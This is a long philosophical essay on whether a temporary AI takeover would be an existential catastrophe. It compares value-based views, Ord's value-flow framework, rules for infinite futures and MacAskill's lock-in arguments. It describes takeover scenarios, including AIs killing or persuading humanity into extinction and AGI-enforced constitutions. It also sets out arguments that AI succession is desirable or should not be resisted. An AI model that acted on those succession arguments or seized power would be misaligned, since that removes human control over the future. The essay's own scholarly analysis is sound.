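Torres also distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On a further-loss view, the absence of everyone who would have lived afterwards is also bad, and may be much worse. On a pro-extinctionist view, Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist, though most people who hold this view also think dying out violently would be very bad.

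Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that uses honest philosophical argument to convince everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over the next 120 years. An equivalence theorist has no objection, because nobody suffers or dies early. A further-loss theorist considers it a colossal tragedy, and a pro-extinctionist would welcome it. If the AI instead kills everybody, all three condemn the killing but disagree about what follows the last death. The equivalence theorist thinks things then stop getting worse, the further-loss theorist thinks they suddenly become far worse, and the pro-extinctionist thinks they improve.

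The further loss could be very large. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another ten million years. That is 62,500 people for each of the eight billion who would die in an extinction today.

Torres is, with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist. On that view, a temporary takeover could be worse than a quick extinction even if humanity recovered completely, because four generations living wretchedly under cruel successors could involve far more suffering. Equivalence theorists have little use for a special category of existential catastrophe, since they think losing all of humanity differs only in degree from losing 99 per cent of it. Further-loss theorists do need the category, but to apply it to a takeover they must decide whether the successors can make up for the loss.

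Pro-extinctionists disagree about humanity's successors. A pessimist who thinks life is not worth living has no reason to prefer a world full of machines that suffer as we do. But Torres also classes as pro-extinctionists the people who want posthumans to replace our species. They would reject the label because their definition of humanity includes posthumans.

### The case for valuing successors

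In *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* (Truthdig, 2024), Torres collects statements from technologists who favour succession. Richard Sutton, a prominent researcher in reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), calls the succession to AI "inevitable" and says we should not resist it, even though the machines may displace us from existence. Google co-founder Larry Page calls digital life a "natural and desirable" next step in cosmic evolution. When someone objected, Page accused him of speciesism, meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

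The argument from inevitability is weak, because an event can be both inevitable and terrible. Page's charge is better, because anybody who counts only *Homo sapiens* has to explain what is so special about the species, and "it is ours" may not satisfy an impartial judge. But the charge doesn't show that a particular AI has whatever does matter.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes in both articles, argues from welfare. If we could give future generations a much better world through a comparatively small sacrifice of our own, we would have a strong moral reason to do so, and replacing our species might be one way. Suppose that the successors in the base case realise three units a year from year 100, instead of one. They make up for the lost century by year 150, and the future comes to 2,999,700 units, almost three times what humanity would have achieved. If all welfare counts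 equally, the takeover was a eucatastrophe despite its dreadful beginning. Shiller's condition that the sacrifice be comparatively small matters here, because a violent takeover is not a small sacrifice for the people who live through it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano takes a more cautious position in a 2018 essay. He notes a common intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants but, as *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* explains, he separates whether an AI deserves moral consideration from whether it would make a good successor. Many people think that animals deserve moral consideration without wanting to put them in charge of the world. His example of a possible good successor is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation of the Earth. Shortly before it reaches our stage of development, we show it the real world and hand over control. We might be glad about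 the future these beings create, even though nobody designed them to want what we want. Christiano would still much rather build an AI that does what people want, because people could then hand over control later, whereas it would be hard to regain once lost.

Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), suspects that many people assign almost no value to a future run by unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximiser. His evidence is partly a Twitter poll he ran himself, which is weak support. He also considers whether AIs that don't share human preferences are less likely to be conscious, or to bring about consciousness, and finds arguments on both sides. He tentatively concludes that, for a total utilitarian, who adds up all welfare regardless of who has it, work on giving AIs human preferences has very uncertain, plausibly neutral value. The same work is much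 more clearly beneficial if the aim is to preserve the human species or to help people now alive. A commenter on the post concedes that none of the objections it lists makes a clear and strong case that unaligned AI has less moral value but, unlike Barnett, doubts that economic production would create most future minds.

More recently, the research group Forethought defended handing over to AIs that pursue whatever is truly good. It gave four replies to the worry that the result would be alien to human values. First, the default future is likely to be far from ideal, so the handover only has to be better than that. Second, human values will change dramatically over long periods anyway. Third, a deal could keep our region of space governed by current values while distant regions produce as much value as possible. Fourth, on many philosophical theories, what is objectively good is what we ourselves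 would want after ideal reflection.

The first of these answers directly challenges the base case, which assumes that the future without a takeover is worth one unit a year. If humans would have achieved only a tenth of that, successors who achieve the full unit are a great improvement. The proposed deal, however, requires humans who can still bargain, so it supports a voluntary handover but offers little to people whom the successors have already overpowered.

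### Consciousness, aims and wrongs

If the successors aren't conscious, the argument from their welfare fails. Torres asks us to compare our world with one that looks identical, where people play music and meet in bars but nobody feels anything. Many longtermists, Torres says, would consider the second world worthless. We can't tell from outward behaviour which kind of world the successors have made, so a visitor in year 100 might see a busy civilisation and be unable to say whether the transition had ended.

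Consciousness wouldn't be enough if the successors' aims were worthless. In Bostrom's scenario of a takeover by an upload, one enhanced mind remakes the world to suit its own egoistic preferences, with results that might be "worse than worthless". The upload keeps the consciousness of the original person, so it could be happy. But one ruler's happiness adds very little to the value of a civilisation, which depends far more on what the ruler builds and how many others it allows to live well. Christiano likewise thinks the preferences of the AIs we build matter much more than their experiences.

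How the successors came to power may also matter. Torres observes that most pessimists and radical environmentalists who favour extinction insist that it be voluntary, whereas the technologists' view is compatible with machines usurping us by force. One can reply that the wrong of the takeover is separate from the value of what comes later. The successors who take over in year 0 commit an atrocity, but the minds that come into existence 1,000 years later had no part in it, and it seems harsh to give their lives no weight because of how their ancestors came to power. The quality of those lives still doesn't excuse the atrocity. Someone who judges the two separately can say that the takeover was monstrous but not an existential catastrophe.

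Humans may also do wrong. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them. Some takeovers might therefore be revolts by mistreated AIs. If the successors have moral standing, what humans do to them to regain power also counts. Suppose that in year 100 humans destroy the successors who would realise three units a year, and go back to realising one. The catastrophe has ended if only *Homo sapiens* counts, but if all minds with moral standing count, humans have just reduced the value of the future from 2,999,700 units to 999,900. That two-thirds loss is enough to make the restoration itself an existential catastrophe at a 50 per cent threshold.

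### Assimilation and consent

After displacement, one can ask separately how the humans and the successors are doing. After assimilation there is only one population, and it may include everybody who was alive before. Suppose that during the century all humans join their minds with the successors'. Nobody dies, and everyone keeps their memories and feels well, but individuals can no longer hold views that the rest of the network rejects. The people have survived, if survival means continuous memory and experience, but *Homo sapiens* probably hasn't, and neither has anyone's independence.

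A measure of welfare may show no loss here. Bostrom's 2002 scheme can, because its existential risks include "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. A whimper need not involve death or suffering, so an assimilation that permanently stripped people of friendship, curiosity or the power to disagree could qualify. If the merged population got those things back after 100 years, the assimilation wouldn't qualify, because the loss would not have been irrevocable.

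Bostrom and Ord also see a danger in refusing to change. Bostrom writes, in a passage Torres quotes, that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Ord says preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander most of its potential. Both therefore judge a merger by the kind of beings it produces.

Torres rejects this approach and regards merging our brains with AI as a route to extinction, because it leads towards a world in which posthumans marginalise or eliminate ordinary humans. Torres's examples include Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. In a July 2026 article for The Nation, *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres warned that many people are getting used to a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity. However, the humanists Torres sides with oppose the replacement or marginalisation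 of our species only if it happens "within the next few centuries or millennia". A 100-year transition falls well inside that period.

These views differ widely on how much consent matters. Finneron-Burns argues that allowing extinction wouldn't be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on people now alive. The argument relies on a theory on which acts are wrong if they break principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the same reasoning would permit a merger that everybody freely chose. For someone who counts only *Homo sapiens*, the merger would be just as great a loss even if everybody consented. For a total utilitarian, consent matters only through its effects on welfare.

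Where it does matter, consent to assimilation is unusually hard to establish. The successors may be able to change what people want, so approval after the merger is poor evidence that it was acceptable. Approval beforehand is better evidence, but only if refusing was a real option. People have little choice if they merge because everyone else has and because those who stay behind will have no work or company. People born into the merged population never got to choose whether to join it.

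The same difficulty comes up if, in year 100, the successors offer to separate everyone again and nearly everyone declines. If their refusal is genuine, forcing them apart would be a second violation, and the merged population may already be the recovered one. If the merger produced the refusal, the transition hasn't ended. People who had never merged might be able to tell which is true, but none would remain after complete assimilation.

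## Comparing the finite loss with the whole future

Whichever population counts, the loss from a takeover has to be compared with everything that population could have had. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord makes this comparison with a graph of value flow, v(t), from the present to the date τ when humanity's future ends. The area under the curve is the value of the future, V, which equals the average value flow multiplied by τ. If an event changes the course of history, the area between the old curve and the new one is the value gained or lost.

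In the base case, the curve is flat, and the takeover lowers it by one unit for the first 100 years. The loss is the area removed from under the curve, which is 100 units.

### What the method assumes

The areas are meaningful only if value can be added up, at least roughly, and each part of it belongs to a date. Many views of value meet these conditions. Ord allows v(t) to include art, knowledge and the environment as well as well-being, and to penalise inequality between people alive at the same time. But the method doesn't suit a view on which the value of history is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. On that view, the harm done by a bad year depends on how many people live in other millennia, so the year has no value of its own to plot. The same problem arises on the view that a century of slavery makes every later achievement worth less.

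Ord also gives a year of good lives the same weight whenever it comes. Economists usually discount the future, but he thinks their reasons don't apply here. A sum of money is worth less later because people could have invested it in the meantime and because later generations will probably be richer, but v(t) measures value itself, not money. Some people may prefer to have good things sooner, but experiments suggest that they are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others. Humanity also might not survive to enjoy the later years, but he would account for that risk by comparing several possible futures rather than by giving the later years of each one less weight.

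Finally, he assumes the future ends at some date, which keeps V finite. Nobody knows the date, so he treats τ as a quantity to vary.

### How bad the century would have to be

Suppose that v(t) is b during a transition of T years and one in every other year. The share of the future lost is then (1 − b) × T / τ. For a century in a future of one million years, this gives:

| v(t) during the century | Units lost | Share of the future |
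|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01% |
| −10 | 1,100 | 0.11% |
| −4,999 | 500,000 | 50% |
| −8,999 | 900,000 | 90% |

At minus 10, each year under the successors is ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good, and the loss is still only about a thousandth of the future. The last two rows show Greaves's two thresholds. If the population stayed at its current size, reaching even the lower threshold would require the average person to suffer about 5,000 times as much as the average person now benefits from being alive.

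But successors who run minds on computers could have a much larger population, and those minds could think much faster than we do. Suppose they run 100 times as many minds as there are people now, at 50 times the speed of a human brain (an illustrative figure), and each mind's life is as bad as a present life is good. Each mind has 50 years of experience in one calendar year, so v(t) is 100 × 50 × −1, or −5,000. The total loss over the century is 500,100 units, just over half the future, even though no individual moment is worse than an ordinary moment now is good.

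This calculation counts time as the minds experience it. If a calendar year of suffering counted the same however fast a mind ran, v(t) would be minus 100 and the loss would be about 1 per cent. Counting experienced time seems right, because a mind that runs 50 times as fast has 50 times as many painful thoughts. Although the transition is short in calendar time, each mind experiences 5,000 years of it, and together they have half as many years of experience as humanity would have had in the million years.

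The sadist's century was a short spike of suffering like this one, and Greaves called it unrealistic. Estimating the computing power the spike would need is one way to test that judgement. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives 10^17 operations per second as a typical estimate of the human brain's processing power, and 10^42 as an estimate of what advanced nanotechnology could extract from one star. The example needs 800 billion minds, a hundred times today's population of eight billion, running at 50 times human speed. That would take about 4 × 10^30 operations per second, or four trillionths of what Bostrom estimates one star could supply. If his figures are even roughly right, physics doesn't rule out the spike, though nobody has built anything like the machine he describes.

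A better reason to doubt it is that the same technology could be used for good. If humanity without the takeover would have run just as many minds at the same speed, all of them happy, for the full million years, the future would have been worth five billion units. A century at minus 5,000 units a year would reduce that by one million, or 0.02 per cent. For a spike to destroy half the future, the bad century has to contain far more experience per year than the good years would have had, or far more intense experience. This could happen if humans would never have created digital minds themselves. It doesn't follow if the survivors ban such minds because of what the successors did with them, since the ban then causes a far larger loss than the century did, and a permanent one.

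Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that people often underestimate the risk that humans or misaligned AIs will spread through space and cause suffering on a cosmic scale. If so, enormous suffering is harder to dismiss as far-fetched. But settling space would take much longer than a century, so this is mainly a worry about long catastrophes. Greaves is probably right that a spike large enough to rival extinction is unlikely, but more because of what the rest of the future would contain than because of any limit on how much successors could make minds suffer.

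The fraction of the future's value that is lost depends on how long the future would have been, as well as on how far value falls during the takeover. If an asteroid were certain to end everything in year 150, the future would be worth 150 units, and the original century at zero would remove 67 per cent of it. That passes the 50 per cent threshold but not the 90 per cent one. A century at zero passes the 50 per cent threshold if humanity would otherwise have lasted less than 200 years, and the 90 per cent threshold if it would have lasted less than about 111. If humanity would have lasted for the Earth's remaining billion habitable years, the loss would be one part in ten million. Ord says that descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times as long.

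The future may also be better per year than the present. Ord expresses the value of the whole future, divided by that of the current century, as the product of two numbers: how much better the average century is than ours, and how many centuries there are. He thinks either number could be a billion or more. If later years in the base case are worth 1,000 times as much as present ones, a takeover that eliminates all value in the present century, but no later value, reduces the total by about one part in ten million. He suggests that a temporary change should count as "lasting" only if it lasts at least a tenth of humanity's future, which is 100,000 years in the base case.

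### A gap or a delay

So far we have assumed that when the takeover ends, civilisation is where it would have been anyway, so only the century itself is lost. But if science and growth stop during the takeover, civilisation may resume in year 100 from where it stood in year 0, and everything after that comes a century late.

Ord calls a shift of the whole curve to an earlier date an advancement, and treats a delay as the reverse. How much is lost to a delay depends on what will eventually end humanity. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he separates causes whose timing is independent of our development, such as the sun burning out, from causes whose timing depends on it, such as exhausted resources or an invention that kills everyone. If the timing is independent, a 100-year delay removes the last 100 years of the future. If it depends on our development, the end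 also comes 100 years later, and civilisation still goes through every stage it would have gone through.

In the base case v(t) is always one, so with a fixed end date a delay reduces total value by 100 units, the same as a gap. If the end date moves with the delay, the delay loses nothing, because the full million units still follow the century at zero. If v(t) is minus 10 during that century, the loss is 1,000 units with a moving end date and 1,100 with a fixed one.

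Gaps and delays differ more when the future improves. Suppose that v(t) would have stayed at one for 10,000 years and then risen to 100 for the remaining 990,000. Humanity still loses 100 units from a gap in the first century, but it loses 10,000 from a century's delay with a fixed end date, because the lost century is then at the later, higher level. The loss from the delay is a hundred times as large, but it is only about 0.01 per cent of the future's total value, which is now 99 million units. A century's delay removes a large share of the value of a million-year future only if the final years are very much better than the average year.

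Bostrom gives the best-known estimates of how many potential lives are lost by delaying space colonisation. He supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10^13 stars. With the computing figures above, each star could support 10^25 simulated human minds, so every century of delay in colonising the supercluster loses about 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. If only biological humans count, and each star can support ten billion of them, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives a second. A takeover that postponed colonisation by 100 years would therefore prevent many times more lives than all of human history has contained.

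Even with these numbers, when colonisation happens matters less than whether it happens. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the base case, with its much shorter future, it is worth a delay of 10,000 years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *astronomical waste*, many writers use that phrase for the cost of never expanding into space, or of expanding badly, although Bostrom's paper is about the cost of expanding late. Anyone who applies the phrase to a temporary takeover should say which cost they mean, because never expanding or expanding badly may be an existential catastrophe, while expanding late, on Bostrom's figures, almost never is.

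### If the future never ends

The share lost in the base case shrinks as the future gets longer. If the future has no end, the total is infinite with or without the takeover, so subtracting one total from the other doesn't give an answer. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that this problem affects anyone who isn't certain that the future is finite, because even a small chance of an endless good future has infinite expected value. It can also affect someone who is certain that it is finite, if the annual risk of extinction might be arbitrarily close to zero.

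Writers on this problem represent the future as an endless list of numbers. Here each number is the value of one century, on a scale where an ordinary century is worth one. Without the takeover the list is (1, 1, 1, …), and with it the list is (0, 1, 1, …). For comparison, (½, ½, ½, …) is a future in which every century is half as good as an ordinary one. The table shows how much worse the last two lists are than the first under six rules.

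| Rule | One lost century: (0, 1, 1, …) | Every century halved: (½, ½, ½, …) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | No difference: both are infinite | No difference: both are infinite |
| Discounting at 5% a year | 99.2% worse | 50% worse |
| Long-run average | No difference | 50% worse |
| Overtaking criterion | Worse, by no stated amount | Worse, by no stated amount |
| Half discounted sum, half long-run average | 49.6% worse | 50% worse |
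| Sum in hyperreal numbers | Worse by an infinitely small share | 50% worse |

Discounting gives the lost century a much larger share of the future's value than the undiscounted sum does. At 5 per cent a year, the first 100 years contain 99.2 per cent of the value of an endless steady future, so losing them is worse than halving the value of every year for ever. The century's share passes the 50 per cent threshold at any rate above about 0.7 per cent a year, and the 90 per cent threshold above about 2.3 per cent. The result also depends on when the loss is judged. At the 5 per cent rate, a century-long takeover that begins 200 years from now removes only 0.006 per cent of the future's value as judged today, but 99.2 per cent as judged by people alive when it begins.

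In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), the economist Graciela Chichilnisky objects to discounting on behalf of later generations. She says that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, the world's output 200 years from now is worth a few hundred thousand dollars today, which implies that nobody should pay more to prevent the Earth's destruction at that date than to buy an apartment. Her arithmetic is wrong. Discounting at that rate over 200 years divides a sum by about 17,000, which would turn an output of 30 trillion dollars into about 1.7 billion. Her objection still holds, though, because even that is absurdly little.

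Chichilnisky calls discounting a "dictatorship of the present". She applies this term to any rule for which, whenever it ranks one future above another, there is some date after which nothing could reverse the ranking. Compare a good century followed by extinction, (1, 0, 0, …), with a bad century under a temporary takeover followed by an endless recovery, (0, 1, 1, …). At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the first scores 0.992 and the second 0.008. Discounting therefore ranks extinction after one good century above the temporary takeover, and no later century could be good enough to change this, because she caps the value of each generation at one.

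The long-run average has the opposite problem. It averages over more and more centuries, so the effect of any finite number of bad ones shrinks to zero. A temporary takeover therefore gets no weight, whether it lasts 100 years or 100 million. Chichilnisky calls this kind of rule a "dictatorship of the future" because changes to any finite number of generations never affect its rankings.

Her two axioms forbid both dictatorships. She also requires a rule to rank every pair of futures and to count a change as an improvement whenever it makes one generation better off and none worse off. A discounted sum plus a long-run average can meet all these requirements. Chichilnisky proves that, under certain regularity conditions, every acceptable rule has this general form, with one part that responds to each generation and another that responds only to the distant future. If the two parts have equal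 weight and the discount rate is 5 per cent, the takeover with recovery scores 0.504, slightly more than the 0.496 for the good century followed by extinction. The lost century removes 49.6 per cent of the future's value, just short of the lower threshold, and slightly more weight on the discounted part would push the loss past it. Whether the takeover is existential therefore depends on the weights, which the axioms don't determine.

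The overtaking criterion adds up each future's value century by century, without discounting, and ranks one above the other if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. The future without the takeover leads by one from the first century onwards, so it is better. But the criterion doesn't measure how much better, which a threshold of 50 or 90 per cent requires. It also can't rank every pair. Suppose that takeovers and recoveries alternate for ever, with values (2, −1, 3, −1, 3, …). Compared with (1, 1, 1, …), this future is ahead after the first century, behind after the second, ahead after the third, and so on, so the criterion ranks neither above the other.

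To measure the difference, Ord uses the hyperreals, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinitely large and infinitely small ones. He identifies the value of a future with its list of running totals. The totals for (1, 1, 1, …) are 1, 2, 3, …, an infinite number he calls ω. The totals for (0, 1, 1, …) are 0, 1, 2, …, which is ω − 1. The takeover destroys exactly one century's value. That is 1/ω of the whole future's value, which is more than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction.

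The method also assigns different losses to gaps and delays. Suppose the centuries would have been worth (1, 2, 3, …). If the takeover leaves a gap, the future becomes (0, 2, 3, …) and the loss is one. If it delays everything by a century, the future becomes (0, 1, 2, …), in which every century is one unit worse, and the loss is ω, which is infinite. This is still an infinitely small share of the total, which is about half of ω squared.

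The hyperreals have their own difficulties. The value of some oscillating futures depends on an arbitrary technical choice in constructing the numbers, and Ord admits that he has no principled reason for using ω as the unit. He also reports a proof that no rule can avoid every such problem. If a rule counts any improvement for one generation as an improvement overall, and reordering finitely many generations doesn't change its ranking, then it either leaves some pairs of futures unranked or cannot be written down explicitly.

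For steady futures like these, the hyperreal sum is the natural extension of the finite calculation, because it registers the loss of a century without discounting. But it also means that no finite loss can be existential if the future is endless and good. Even a takeover that lasted a billion years, with any finite amount of suffering, would remove only an infinitely small share of the future's value. Greaves's permanence condition would then exclude no further cases, since even her sadist's victims would be too few to make the loss existential. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to reject shares of value as the test, because the result follows from dividing a finite loss by an infinite total.

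### What the percentage leaves out

Many people will think this arithmetic goes wrong even when the future is finite. If eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, a century of takeover ruins about ten billion lives, and "0.01 per cent" seems an indecent description of that. The percentage also varies with the length of the whole future, even if the victims suffer just as much. A century is 67 per cent of a future of 150 years, 0.01 per cent of a future of a million years, and 0.00001 per cent of a future of a billion. The percentage measures how much of humanity's future the takeover destroys, but it is a poor guide to how terrible the takeover is.

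Whether a temporary takeover counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how good the rest of the future would have been. Because Greaves uses extinction as the benchmark, it doesn't matter where the scale's zero lies. But the loss from extinction can be small. If the future's good and bad nearly cancelled out, and v(t) averaged only 0.0001, the whole million years would be worth 100 units, and a century at minus one would offset all of it.

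Two takeovers can leave notches of the same size and still differ morally. In one, everybody spends the century in dreamless sleep. In the other, the successors torture half the population and keep the other half in bliss, so that the good and the bad cancel. In both cases v(t) is zero, unless it includes a penalty for inequality. Ord says that his framework doesn't cover parts of morality that don't concern value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. If it is wrong to rule people without their consent, the graph doesn't show that wrong, and a long future afterward doesn't make it any smaller.

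Losing 0.01 per cent of the future for certain is as bad, in expected value, as a one in ten thousand chance of losing all of it. Someone who judges only by expected value should therefore be indifferent between the base-case takeover and a one in ten thousand chance that humanity dies out painlessly tomorrow. A million years at the present population would contain about 100 trillion lives, and one ten-thousandth of that is ten billion, the number of lives in the lost century. Whether the takeover and the extinction risk are equally bad depends on whether ten billion lives that never begin are as great a loss as ten billion lived under the successors. Total utilitarians accept that they are, provided the welfare lost is the same. Anyone who thinks extinction is bad only for the people it kills will consider the takeover much worse.

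## Asking whether the transition leaves a lasting mark

The base case assumes that v(t) returns to one in year 100. Suppose it returns to 0.99 instead and stays there. The loss during the transition is still 100 units, but the loss over the remaining 999,900 years is 9,999 units, about 100 times as much. The two losses are equal if the lasting drop is 0.01 per cent, and with any larger drop, most of the loss comes after year 100.

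A lasting drop of 1 per cent is still far too small to be an existential catastrophe. v(t) would have to stay about 50 per cent lower permanently for the future to lose half its value, and about 90 per cent lower for it to lose 90 per cent. The century itself adds almost nothing to either loss, so whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends almost entirely on its lasting effects.

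The mark may also fade. If v(t) is 0.5 when the transition ends and the shortfall then halves every 1,000 years, the later loss comes to about 720 units, or 0.07 per cent of the future. Even if v(t) is still zero in year 100, the total loss reaches half the future only if the shortfall takes at least about 435,000 years to halve. Unless the century itself contained an enormous amount of suffering, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only if its effects last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime.

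### Reasons to expect convergence

The long-run future is path-dependent if it depends on what happened earlier, and it converges if it comes out the same regardless. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of a series by the philosopher William MacAskill, replies to people who expect convergence. They think the effects of what we do now will "wash out" over long periods, though they usually make an exception for extinction. History partly supports this view, since civilisation has been in constant flux and few regimes or doctrines have lasted.

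Part of the reason is that people die and their children disagree with them. The physicist Max Planck is often paraphrased as saying that science progresses one funeral at a time, and moral progress may work similarly. If so, people in year 100 might still believe much of what the successors taught them, but their descendants in year 300 would believe very little of it.

Moral reasoning might also lead different societies to the same conclusions. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes three ways this could happen. Many disagreements that seem to be about values may really be about facts, such as which economic policies work, and better evidence would settle them. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, people might discover them as they discovered the laws of physics. Even if there are none, people's values might converge once everyone had thought them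 through. If any of these is right, it matters less who holds power in year 100, provided they keep thinking and act on what they conclude.

In *Better Futures*, a series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) doubts that reasoning will produce enough agreement. If there are moral facts, the truth may strike most people as weird or even alien. If believing a moral truth motivates people to act on it, they may prefer not to learn it. If believing it doesn't motivate them, they can learn it and carry on as before. If there are no moral facts, agreement is even harder. Two classical utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, might still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

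This argument depends on another claim in the series, that a future has to get many details right to achieve most of its potential value. If almost any free, peaceful and prosperous civilisation achieves most of what matters, much less agreement is needed, and societies that recovered from the takeover in quite different ways could all have a v(t) close to one.

Economic growth might favour good values even if reasoning doesn't. People who care about the distant future save more, and may have more children, so their share of wealth and population tends to rise. MacAskill answers that a patient egoist or a patient fanatic would save just as much. If people soon make the decisions that settle the long-run future, patient people may also have too little time to become dominant.

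Convergence limits the harm from the takeover to the bad century, plus whatever is lost before the effects fade. This is true whether all paths lead to a wonderful future or a dreadful one, so convergence isn't necessarily good.

### How a mark could last

MacAskill argues that a turbulent past doesn't guarantee a turbulent future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. People who wanted to control the future have always been limited by their own deaths, by children whose values they couldn't choose, and by institutions that stopped serving their aims. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than humans, could remove these limits.

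He counts an effect as mattering in the long run only if it could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good we should expect the distant future to be.

Suppose the successors in the base case want their constitution to outlive them. The Forethought essay describes how a world power might do this. The power would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and make all military and police machines obey it. It would store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that encode what a trained network has learned, in several places. It would also reload the original from time to time to check that the working versions hadn't drifted from their goals. This would be like letting the US Supreme Court ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. The constitution would stay in force even if all the successors died in year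 100.

Rulers could also live indefinitely by uploading their minds. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Digital rulers don't age, so their doctrines wouldn't die out with one generation. Rulers who can design new beings don't need to live forever, because they can choose the preferences of future generations. Their subjects would then support the regime without surveillance. If humans overthrew such a regime, millions of citizens might sincerely want it back.

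People may also learn to modify themselves precisely. A believer could make their faith immune to any evidence, or a party member could make their loyalty irrevocable. If humans did this under pressure during the century, removing the successors wouldn't undo the changes.

Other changes would make it less likely that anything disrupts a ruler's plans. Once people have invented nearly everything that can be invented, no new technology will upset the existing order. Better forecasting would prevent many mistakes, and a single world power would have no foreign rivals.

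Space settlement could have a similar effect if it is easier to defend a star system than to conquer one. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not. Attackers would have to cross many light-years in plain view, and a cloud of dust could destroy ships travelling close to the speed of light. He also estimates that sending small, fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take no more energy than the sun gives out in minutes or hours. But he doesn't think secure borders alone would stop a society from changing, because ideas could still cross them.

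A takeover on Earth could therefore end after the successors had claimed everything else. Suppose that 60 per cent of the future's value would have come from other star systems, and the successors' probes hold them all for worthless projects. Even if Earth recovers completely in year 100, about 60 per cent of the future's value is lost, which passes the lower of Greaves's two thresholds. The restored humans might be able to reclaim those systems. In MacAskill's sketch, the probes build radio telescopes to receive further instructions, so a new government could try to redirect them, though they might not obey.

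Rulers don't need all of these powers at the start. A world government that is very likely to stay in power for ten years could use that time to find a way to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government has a chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly risk of falling eventually shrinks faster than one over its age.

If successors lose power after 100 years, their values might still have reached escape velocity even though their rule did not. MacAskill is much more concerned about whether values persist than about whether particular rulers do. His example is the founders of the United States, whose liberal ideas have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the country is the first to build superintelligence and uses AI to enforce institutions based on those ideas, the founders will have influenced the very distant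 future. Cruel successors could have a lasting influence in the same way.

How plausible this is depends largely on technology that doesn't exist yet. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post about an earlier argument that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, admits that its series' treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. MacAskill suggests that rival countries could build AIs to enforce treaties between them, but each side would have to trust a machine that the other had helped to build. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote deceptive software for checking nuclear disarmament that had to look honest to expert judges. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little fissile material as a genuine weapon. Better tools for reading an AI's neural weights might solve this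 problem, though other technology might make deception easier.

### Lock-in and loss

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is quoted in the Forethought essay as defining a feature of the world as locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Global value lock-in happens when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

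Other definitions require something to stay the same. *What is lock-in?* includes one under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The post also reports an earlier definition by Riedel, under which values are locked in if a single AGI makes the world's highest-level decisions and its values never change.

By any of these definitions, the successors' rule isn't locked in, because it ends. But under the definition by Finnveden and his co-authors, a temporary takeover can still be a lock-in event. If the successors destroy every political tradition except one, the surviving tradition may develop in many directions after year 100 and look quite different every few centuries, but most of the futures that were possible before the takeover are no longer possible.

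Whether lock-in is a catastrophe depends on which futures it rules out. If people come out of the century determined never to let anybody hold so much power again, several kinds of tyranny may become almost impossible. That would be lock-in, but it would also be an improvement. If it permanently raised v(t) by 1 per cent, the total gain would be about a hundred times the 100 units lost.

A takeover can also leave a lasting mark whose expected value is zero. Suppose it is equally likely to raise or lower v(t) by 10 per cent for ever. The lasting effect is 99,990 units in either direction, but the two possibilities cancel in expectation, so the expected loss is only the 100 units lost during the century itself. It is easier to argue that AI could make arrangements last than to say whether those arrangements would be better or worse than the alternative. MacAskill argues that a human dictatorship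 would tend to be worse, because people who seize power are more likely to be sadists or psychopaths and because a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. The point about personality may not apply to AI successors, whose motives depend on how people trained them.

He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean, so it measures how uncertain the value is. Suppose the future will be worth either one million units or nothing, with equal chances. The variance falls by a third if events this century move the chance of the good outcome to about 79 per cent or about 21 per cent. At 21 per cent, the expected value falls from 500,000 units to about 211,000, a loss of 58 per cent, which is enough for an existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold.

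The estimate in the Forethought essay covers everything that might happen this century, and more than half of the reduction comes from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. MacAskill presents the estimate as his own view and doesn't derive it from a model.

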